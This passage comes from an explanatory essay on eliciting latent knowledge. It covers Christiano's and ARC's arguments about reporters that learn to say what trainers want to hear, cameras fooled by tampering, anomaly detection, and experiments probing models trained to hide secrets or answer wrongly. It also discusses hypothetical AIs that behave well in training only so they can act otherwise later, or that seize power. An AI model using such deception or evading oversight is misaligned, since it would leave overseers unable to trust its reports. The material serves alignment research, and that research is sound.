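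The most damaging reply to Flint was that an AI keeps learning after its design is finished. A commenter working on hand-written learning algorithms imagined an AI whose builders understand every part of it when they first switch it on. If it then reads a book, what it learns is again the product of a search, and its builders may understand that no better than they understand a trained network today. Flint agreed that the finished AI would have to search for explanations and plans, and mainly wanted the basic architecture to be designed. The commenter replied that even with an understandable architecture, the alignment problems remain very hard, including the one Christiano had described. The AI would work out what Alice is thinking after its builders had finished, so understanding how they built it wouldn't be enough to get the answer out.

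## Honest reports and answers that merely satisfy the trainer

Developers who want to know what Alice is thinking could try training a model to tell them. They have no correct answers to train it on, but they can reward answers that sound plausible and agree with each other. Christiano objected that this may reward a model just as much for working out what its trainer wants to hear.

### Three models and a count of bits

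His argument compares three models. M can answer questions only about facts that people can check, such as what Alice will say. M\*, the honest reporter, can also put what M has learned about Alice into words. If the trainer asks whether Alice is happy, M\* reports what its picture of her psychology implies. BAD, the instrumental policy, replaces the trainer's question with the question of which answer the trainer would like best. M can already answer that, because people can check the trainer's reactions just as they can check Alice's words.

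Consistency checks easily separate M from M\*. Suppose the trainer asks whether Alice likes her job, and later whether she would keep it if she won the lottery. M fails because it has no machinery for describing her thoughts, and it won't produce a coherent story by accident, since that would also take extra machinery. M\* passes because both answers describe the same state of mind. BAD also passes, because it uses M to predict that contradictory answers would displease the trainer. When the trainer can check an answer, BAD gives its best estimate, because no other answer would score better.

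Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 1,000 bits to describe M, the translation in M\* adds 200, and the substitution in BAD adds 50. M is the simplest but fails the checks. M\* (1,200 bits) and BAD (1,050 bits) pass every check, so a training method that selects the simplest passing model will pick BAD. If each extra bit halves a model's initial chances, BAD starts out 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) times as likely as M\*. Additional checks that both models pass won't change that ratio.

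Nobody knows the real numbers, and M\* might need fewer bits than BAD. Suppose the substitution takes 300 bits instead of 50, so that BAD needs 1,300 and M\* needs 1,200. But a true answer sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainer, as when Alice smiles all day but is miserable. If the trainer marks down 20 true answers, and each markdown counts against M\* as much as 10 extra bits would, its total rises to 1,400. BAD predicts what the trainer will believe, so its total stays at 1,300 and it wins. More questions of this kind would increase its lead.

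The argument assumes that M understands its own training. If M is weak, BAD will misjudge the trainer and may score worse than M\*. Christiano expected this protection to be gone by the time models reached human level. He was also sceptical of any plan that depends on a smart model not understanding its own situation, because he expected such plans to break down over time.

He saw one possible weakness in BAD: it should take slightly more computation than simply reporting the truth, because it first determines what is true and then selects an answer. However, developers can't just favor models that use less computation instead of simpler ones, because they would probably get less capable models.

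### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which made this problem its main subject. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, restate it with a story about an AI that runs a vault holding a diamond and full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

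The predictor must in some sense represent the difference, since it can predict what the camera will show in both cases. Christiano and colleagues use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of getting a model to report such facts. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

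The reporter might learn to be a direct translator, the counterpart of M\*. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and names the place. The reporter might instead become a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give identical answers whenever the video shows what really happened. If a robber fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

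A human simulator copies the way people judge a video. It is narrower than BAD, which adapts to any check its trainer invents. But it poses the same difficulty for developers, because people supplied the training answers, and the most accurate way to reproduce those answers is to predict what people would say. If the people make even one mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the direct translator.

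Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method, and another, the breaker, describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. For simplicity, they usually assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on certain others. A successful counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, which is much weaker than showing that it would fail on a real network. They accept this because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

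### Penalties for a dishonest reporter

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers could try to select the honest one by some other property, such as its size. In the vault example, a penalty on complexity seems to favour honesty when the predictor is small. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the dictionary may grow too. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as something stranger, the dictionary's entry for "diamond" could be very long. Once the dictionary is longer than the human model, the penalty favours the simulator, as in the first bit count.

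A penalty on computing time has better prospects. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to reason from the video again. This advantage might even grow with the predictor. But the penalty can still fail if the training questions are fairly easy to answer with human-style reasoning. The simulator's computing time then stays fixed, while the time the translator needs to search for the right entries keeps rising as the predictor grows. Harder questions would help only if the direct translator could answer them and the simulator couldn't do so quickly. Neither could read an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that somebody might find a suitable set of questions.

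In a refinement of this idea, developers also penalize the reporter according to how far the predictor's computation has to run before the reporter can answer. The predictor computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes the final video, so the honest answer should be available earlier. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can predict that no person will notice anything, but it can't yet predict whether the diamond will go missing. A reporter penalized for answering late can stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

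Developers can also compare answers across different scenes. For example, two robberies might be nearly identical except that a corner of the fake picture is visible in one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and a person who saw both answers would be suspicious. This makes dishonesty harder, since the reporter can't predict which other scenes the person will compare. But it could learn to give whatever answers look consistent under the available checks, which is BAD again. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. The strategy may also take little computation, since the amount depends mostly on how people judge consistency and not on the size of the predictor. They call this argument far from watertight.

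In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and describes a counterexample to every main family of proposals. The most popular idea was to reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers should help, because they carry information that isn't in the video. But a dishonest reporter could hide the same information in a code. For example, if people can't check what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can use its answers about the moon to send messages to the second AI.

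Christiano had earlier suggested questioning two models that can't communicate, hoping the truth would be the easiest story for them to agree on. He thought that particular scheme was pretty unlikely to work. Two human simulators would also agree, because they simulate the same human.

### Using an earlier model to check a later one

Christiano was a bit more hopeful about using the model from one stage of training to check its successor. A weak model may answer straightforwardly because it doesn't understand its trainer well enough to do anything else. If each model differs only slightly from the one before it, the earlier model might catch the later one switching from reporting what it believes to saying what earns a reward.

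Several entrants for the ARC prize turned this into a method. They would train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise the difference between one reporter and the next instead of the size of the whole reporter. Suppose the first direct translator takes 100 bits and each new predictor adds 50 bits to the dictionary, while a human simulator takes 1,000 bits. After 40 updates, the direct translator has grown to 2,100 bits, and an ordinary complexity penalty would favour the simulator. But at every step the choice was between 50 bits to stay honest and about 1,000 to switch, so the reporter should have stayed honest. (These numbers are invented too.)

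The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One predictor might track every cell, while another tracks gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and there may be no intermediate method. A predictor could introduce the second method gradually, giving it 1% of the weight at first, but the reporter would need a complete new dictionary to translate even that 1%. If the dictionary takes 3,000 bits and a human simulator takes 1,000, adding the simulator is simpler. The reporter could then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and tell people what they expect about everything else.

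This problem seems more serious for a system that makes sudden discoveries than for one that improves in small steps. IDA also relies on each overseer staying slightly ahead of the next model, so a new way of predicting could open the same gap.

### Giving the human more help

Better training answers might remove the human simulator's advantage. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses one, and the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that copies the observer gets this scene wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

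But a reporter can also answer correctly by simulating a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, and no person could have staged one for the training data.

The natural next step is to use amplification to extend what people understand. AI assistants trained by IDA or debate could do research and explain the results to the operator, who could then stage and label much more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues think this plan fails in the worst case, even assuming the assistants are perfectly safe and report their findings as honestly as they can.

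Their reason is that training on data may produce some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than research that people can follow. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation than training an equally accurate model that only predicts the shape. Suppose the predictor took 1 million units of computation and assistants would need 50 million to teach people everything it learned. An aligned developer with only slightly more than 1 million units available will get labels from people who understand part of what the predictor learned. The reporter can then learn to simulate those better-informed people, and it will be wrong wherever they are. This is the same objection as the one from search, but about knowledge instead of skill.

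### Learning the prior

In 2020, about a month after describing inaccessible information, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to get the knowledge by search and keep it in a form people can use. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained it more fully in 2021 under the name "imitative generalisation".

A network trained on one kind of data and used on another has to generalise, and it may do so in ways no person would find sensible. In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs stands on snow, so a network trained to tell breeds apart may learn that a husky is any dog with a lot of white in the lower half of the picture. It will then fail on huskies that stand on grass.

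Learning the prior searches for a text instead, or some other body of hypotheses that people can read. Call it *Z*. Developers pick the *Z* that maximises

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

where Prior(*Z*) is how plausible a person finds *Z* before seeing the data, and P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability that a person who takes *Z* as true would give to the correct label *y* for photograph *x*. The sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Models learn to predict both judgments, so that people don't have to make each one themselves.

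Suppose there are 100 photographs, and someone who follows either the rule about snow or the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" would give each correct label a probability of 90%. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities then add up to about −15 for both rules. If people give the rule about wolves a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rule about snow 1 in 1,000,000, adding the logarithms of the priors brings the totals to about −25 and −35. The rule about wolves has the higher total only because of its prior.

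People then use the winning *Z* to label a sample of the new photographs, and an ordinary network learns to imitate those labels. This network only has to answer questions of the kind it trained on, and people have used their judgment to generalise to the new photographs.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that some risk of rare failures remains. Suppose the network trains on *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* new questions, and each answer has a 1 in 10*N* chance of being catastrophic. The network has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of the answers, and that developers would need another way to handle failures too rare to appear in training.

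The method also has to produce better than human-level predictions. If a person can read only a few pages of *Z*, the result may be worse than a network trained directly on the data. Christiano therefore wanted *Z* to be as large as a library, with amplification or debate to apply it. Two AIs might debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages to a judge who has read almost none of it. A commenter asked whether amplification could go back to the original data instead of using *Z*. Barnes replied that the system might then have to work through the whole dataset at arbitrary points in its tree of questions, which she considered a ridiculous amount of computation.

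It isn't clear what form a *Z* of that size should take. It might be a neural network with notes on what each part does, such as "this neuron detects a dog's ears". A false note, such as one calling a snow detector a husky detector, could fit the data equally well. But a person could see that ears, fur and tails make no difference to the supposed husky detector, and give that version a low prior. Nobody has shown which notes would let a person understand a large network this well. Christiano later came to think that a competitive *Z* would have to look quite a lot like a network's weights, and wondered whether he had only restated the original problem.

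In 2020 he had thought the proposal might deal with inaccessible information altogether. The ELK report gives a reason why it wouldn't. The hypotheses that predict the camera best may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code that simulates our universe. People could run it and watch the video it produced, but they would still have to find themselves in it. They might quickly recognise the right correspondence once they saw it, which is the hope behind the bridging hypotheses of Christiano's earlier work. But a search for a reporter could also find a human simulator. The discussion in *notes on learning the prior* likewise lists "something like ELK" as one of two remaining routes to safety.

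### The normal reason for a picture of a diamond

ARC then switched from training a reporter to answer questions to looking for a way to tell whether the predictor had reached a familiar conclusion in an unfamiliar way. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of scenes in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. The developers find an explanation for why the predictor so often predicts a picture of a diamond in these scenes, which might be that light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. When a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond, they check whether that explanation still accounts for it. The explanation no longer holds if the robber has left a replica or put a screen in front of the camera.

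This requires a precise idea of what an explanation is. ARC has been trying to formalise heuristic arguments, since nobody expects to prove that a network's weights make diamonds stay put. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate that new considerations can revise. A typical one treats two things as independent until somebody points out a connection. Suppose one neuron is active 10% of the time and another 20%. The first estimate is that both are active at once 2% of the time. If someone then shows that they respond to the same edge in the picture, the estimate might rise to 9%.

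The diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and the developers don't know which are the bad ones. They assume only that the bad reasons together account for less than some small fraction ε of the training cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases is "plausibly good". The system flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to account for it. The table gives two invented training sets, with ε set to 0.5%.

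| Why the diamond appears safe | Training set with robberies | Training set with few robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to take it | 90% | 99.6% |
| The vault's defences stop the robber | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| The robber tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In both training sets, the other two reasons cover 99.9% of cases without tampering, so the system correctly flags tampering. When the training set includes many robberies, the system accepts a successful defence, because the remaining reasons cover only 90.1% of cases. But when the set includes few robberies, they cover 99.7%, which is enough to count as plausibly good, so the system wrongly flags a successful defence as tampering.

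Rejecting new defences is a serious drawback for a system that has to compete, because developers want a very capable AI to find new ways of achieving a goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If no robber comes, or the defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is there. If a robber tampers with the sensors, the readings agree because of what the robber did. A test that traces both readings to their common cause might therefore accept the new defence and still reject the tampering. At the time of the post, ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

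The same test could catch an AI that behaves well in training only so that it survives to pursue some other goal later. Its good answers and its later bad ones would come from the same parts of the network, but by different mechanisms. An alarm would let developers shut the system down and retrain it, though the alarm may come too late if the first bad action is catastrophic. The test also depends on finding the explanations, and ARC saw a good chance that this would be impossible.

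### Estimating failures without waiting for them

By 2025 ARC had moved to the narrower goal of estimating what a network does on average, including how often it does something terrible. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls finding ELK philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

The usual way to estimate this is to run the network on random inputs and count. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how someone could do much better by using knowledge of the network's structure. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million, so the chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by counting alarms would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each of them separately, with about 3 million runs in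 all.

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a short enough explanation of the network's structure. Let M(*x*) be the network's output on input *x*, and G the estimate of its average. In about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the method should achieve

(G − 𝔼[M(*x*)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(*x*)]

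The right side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. For a network that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005. ARC's full statement also averages over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that a network behaves on unexamined inputs as it does on examined ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough argument puts its average output at 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would raise the estimate only to about 0.0001, because there is no reason yet to think the outputs on other inputs are similar. The rule is meant to protect against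 a network that behaves well only when observed.

An algorithm, not a person, would use the explanations to calculate the estimate, so they could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. This avoids having to translate alien concepts into words, but it also means that nobody learns what Alice is thinking.

The clearest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple layered networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats sampling in theory and in experiments. But it applies to untrained networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything that could go unreported. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve these estimates.

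*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's whole plan, as understood by one ARC researcher speaking only for himself. The plan is to watch a network throughout its training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use these records to estimate how often the finished network would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch the training because a finished network might be impossible to decipher. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

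The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to make better estimates, and says that continued failure there would be a major warning sign. Mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. This matters a great deal for ELK because anomaly detection was the part of the programme meant to distinguish a diamond that is safe from one that only looks safe on camera.

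The time needed to find the explanation could also be a problem. The Alignment Research Center hopes it would be no longer than the time needed to train the network, and considers the resulting 100% overhead a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In 2018, Christiano said he would be pessimistic if the overhead stayed that high as systems grew.

### What still depends on amplification

Neither anomaly detection nor the penalties on size, computing time and inconsistency use amplification to produce honest answers. But amplification affects how hard it is for the penalties to work, because the human simulator ARC has in mind imitates a person with all the AI help that money can buy. Developers would use such help to produce the training labels, so a penalty has to favour honesty over simulating that person as well as over simulating an unaided one.

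Learning the prior depends directly on amplification or debate once *Z* is too big for one person to read. Christiano and colleagues also combine learning the prior, amplification and ELK in a larger plan, which they illustrate with an absurd example. Suppose the best way to train a very intelligent AI were to reward it for baking delicious cakes. Such an AI might eventually seize power and force everyone to give its cakes full marks. To avoid this, developers would use learning the prior to find instructions that let an amplified human bake equally good cakes. If the instructions included an incomprehensible model of the world, a solution to ELK would translate it. The amplified human would then use the translation to judge which futures keep people safe and able to decide things for themselves, and those judgments would train the final AI. Christiano and colleagues thought that much of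 the plan's difficulty lay in solving ELK.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) newer plan still needs an overseer, because estimating how often a network causes a catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe. As a simple starting point, ARC imagines a detector made of several copies of GPT-5 that together investigate whether an output is suspicious. This detector is very close to an amplified overseer without the human. If the network is smarter than the detector, it may find harmful outputs that the detector judges safe, and even a perfect estimate of how often the detector flags an output would miss them.

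## Experiments on reading out what models know

An overseer who can't rely on a model's answers might still find the information she wants in its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers have tried this on language models and on AlphaZero, with some success, but they needed the right answers to tell whether a method worked. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that researchers couldn't measure progress in an experiment on questions that human experts can't answer.

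These experiments test methods on facts that people can check. Christiano's definition counts such facts as accessible, so none of the experiments extracts inaccessible information. Researchers withhold an answer they know, run the method and see whether it recovers the answer. A good result is relevant to facts that nobody can check only if the method would work the same way on them.

### Looking for truth without labels

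In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending with "Yes" and the other with "No". The researchers record the model's activations at the end of each text. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the next step can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

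They then train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. This probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is its number for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ its number for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

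The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". Its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both and zero for one that gives 1 and 0. Calculating the loss doesn't require a label for whether cats are mammals.

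The loss would also be 0.05 if the probe gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", so training can't determine which end of the scale means "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. They also describe a way to choose the reading without labels, in principle.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six models on ten standard datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Guessing would have been right half the time. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. (Both averages leave out one model that had trained on nine of the datasets.) A probe trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed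 only about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the probe.

A smaller test came closer to the problem of a model that gives false answers. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping the model would keep answering wrongly. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is a good sign, but it comes from one model whose answers were still mostly right.

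### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features inside a language model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If it does, the probe would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and if it doesn't, the reverse. The two numbers would always add up to 1 and the probe would always be fully confident, so its loss would be zero, the same as for a perfect detector of truth.

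The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it. So Farquhar and colleagues, who included Rohin Shah, ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect perfectly which word had been added. Others hadn't, although they differed only in their random starting values.

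Real data rarely contain anything so odd, but they often contain opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then gave her view of each review, which the researchers chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's view rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe may only have detected whether the word for Alice's view matched the word at the end of the text.

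A third experiment removed this shortcut. Alice had to name the topic of a passage, and the examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer for the final passage. When the topic was a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. Two other methods that need no labels mostly gave the right answer here.

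The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the right answers in all these experiments. An ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the answers. The methods without labels picked up whatever was most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains this through the subtraction step in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the word at the end, but the next most prominent difference needn't be whether the text is true.

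The experiments with Alice matter more for inaccessible information than the banana experiments, because the hard part of getting an honest reporter is separating what a model represents as true from what it predicts a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what they write. Each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency checks may not single out the model's own beliefs. Burns had hoped that few enough features would pass the checks for people to go through them one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be too many.

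They also found that the wording of the prompt affects accuracy. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the results improved when the prompt asked for literal interpretation, whether or not it included an imaginary professor to follow that instruction. A researcher who doesn't already know the answers has no principled way to choose the best prompt.

### Labels that predict each other

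The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also uses no correct labels, but it trains the whole model instead of a probe. A pretrained model first labels every question. A program then fixes any contradictions, such as when the model has accepted two different answers to the same sum. The program divides the questions into groups, trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group, so a label is kept if the copy predicts it. Once every group has been relabeled, the model trains on the new labels and the cycle repeats.

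According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones, including debate, have matched the results of training on correct labels. This is much better than CCS did, though the result again depends on datasets with answers. In the paper's theory, these methods work by looking for the set of answers that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model, a property the paper calls coherence. A theorem states that this succeeds when the pretrained model's probabilities are already a good approximation to the process that generates the data.

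A hypothetical example shows why this condition matters. Suppose a model labels 1,000 sums and gets 100 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a copy trained on the other labels will learn addition and correct most of them. If the model instead makes the same mistake on every sum with a negative number, the copy will learn that mistake along with addition, because it is just as predictable. A model trained on people's writing may start with systematic mistakes like this on questions where people share a misconception. An answer key would expose them, but on questions nobody can check, the wrong answers would look as coherent as the right ones.

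### A model that is wrong whenever Bob is present

Mallen and colleagues made the difference between a model's output and its knowledge much larger. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. They produced 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 27 + 45 = 72 and accepts 27 + 45 = 82. In another set, Bob looks for words such as "not" and "never" to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

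The researchers trained probes on questions with Alice's name, using the correct labels, then applied them to questions with Bob's. A probe that is accurate for Alice might have learned to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Bob's questions can distinguish these possibilities because only there does the model's output differ from the correct answer.

A probe's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so a useless probe would score 0.5. The ceiling was the score a probe can achieve when the model is answering as Alice, and the floor was the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The best method scored 89% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. When the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 75% of the way. In that test the floor averaged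 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the probe scored about 0.79.

Both figures come from probes trained on correct labels. CCS recovered 54% in the same easy-to-hard test, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended. The lower result fits what Farquhar and colleagues had found.

The models apparently worked out the correct answer even when they didn't need it to produce Bob's answers. They did need it for addition, where a model has to work out that the sum is 72 before it can tell that 82 is wrong in Bob's particular way. But a model can spot the word "never" without knowing whether two sentences contradict each other, and on those questions the best method still recovered 86% of the gap. Training had still given the models a reason to represent the correct answer, because they had to produce it whenever Alice's name appeared. An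 AI whose training never rewarded the correct answer might not represent it so clearly.

The easy questions represent those that people can check, and the hard ones those they can't. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap, so the activations on those questions contained almost all the information. The shortfall from 98% to 75% therefore came from having to learn on Alice's easy questions. The 75% is an average over results that varied widely, and on science questions the same method recovered only 40%. In a real application, nobody could measure the shortfall, because the hard questions would have no labels.

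Mallen and colleagues also built a simple version of anomaly detection, the approach that ARC has mostly put aside. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer of the network on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case lay from that pattern. Bob's hard questions looked more anomalous than Alice's hard ones 95% of the time, even though the detector was built without any examples of Bob. This is impressive, but the task is easier than ARC's, which is to distinguish a new way of protecting the diamond from a new way of fooling the camera. A comparable test here would need a third character who answers truthfully in an unfamiliar way.

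### Secrets planted by the experimenters

Other researchers train a specific secret into a model and then try to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was trained on.

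The researchers tried to recover the word by questioning the model and by looking inside it, and both approaches were effective. One tool for looking inside, the logit lens, takes the activations from an intermediate layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into words. If "tree" is prominent halfway through the network but absent from the output, the lens can show it. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

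In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same group made the secrets harder to get by direct questioning. They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model acted as an auditor and had to guess the secret with the help of various techniques, many of which beat simple baselines. In the most effective one, the auditor's side wrote the first words of the model's reply, and the model revealed the secret as it completed the text. This technique didn't require looking inside the network.

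This finding limits what the experiment can show about inaccessible information. A model that denies a fact but completes a sentence with it can already put that fact into words, and training has only taught it not to do so in direct answers. Christiano worries about cases where the model never developed that ability. The researchers also knew the secrets, so they could tell which completions revealed them and which were invented.

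Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a more general tool. They trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. In the standard training, the oracle learns from conversations about activations, from yes-or-no classification tasks, and from predicting the words before or after the point where the activations were taken. Given the activations of a model playing Taboo, an oracle reported that the model was trying to make the user guess a word, and that the word was "tree". Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on tasks very different from their training, and found that more varied training consistently improved their performance.

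An activation oracle is close to what ARC called a reporter, and it can go wrong in a similar way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answers from that text. For example, if the text says that Alice slammed the door, the oracle may report that she is angry whether or not the model represented her as angry. The answer might be correct without being evidence of what the model knows. In Taboo, the hints are meant to help a reader guess the word, so an oracle could guess correctly from the hints rather than from the model's representation of the secret word.

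The paper proposes using better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once. It also recommends training on text the model wrote itself and feeding the activations into the oracle more strongly. But it expects the largest improvements to come from a better version of the task that needs no labels. Predicting nearby words doesn't obviously help, because an oracle can do well at it by getting very good at reconstructing text.

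*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter inside the model by training a second persona that shares the model's internal states. It cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. This may help the persona access what the model knows, but it still has to learn honesty from examples that people can check, so it could become an instrumental policy, as an outside reporter could.

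*MechELK* (2026) combines several of these techniques. The method first locates the parts of a network that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, for example by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. It then tests whether those parts affect the answer or only correlate with it. Finally, it adjusts the activations to bring the knowledge out, without changing the model's weights. *MechELK* claims to find latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer is wrong or evasive. Even if independent tests confirm that figure, the method has been tested with the help of people who knew the right answers, since someone had to know them to classify the model's answers as wrong.

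### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

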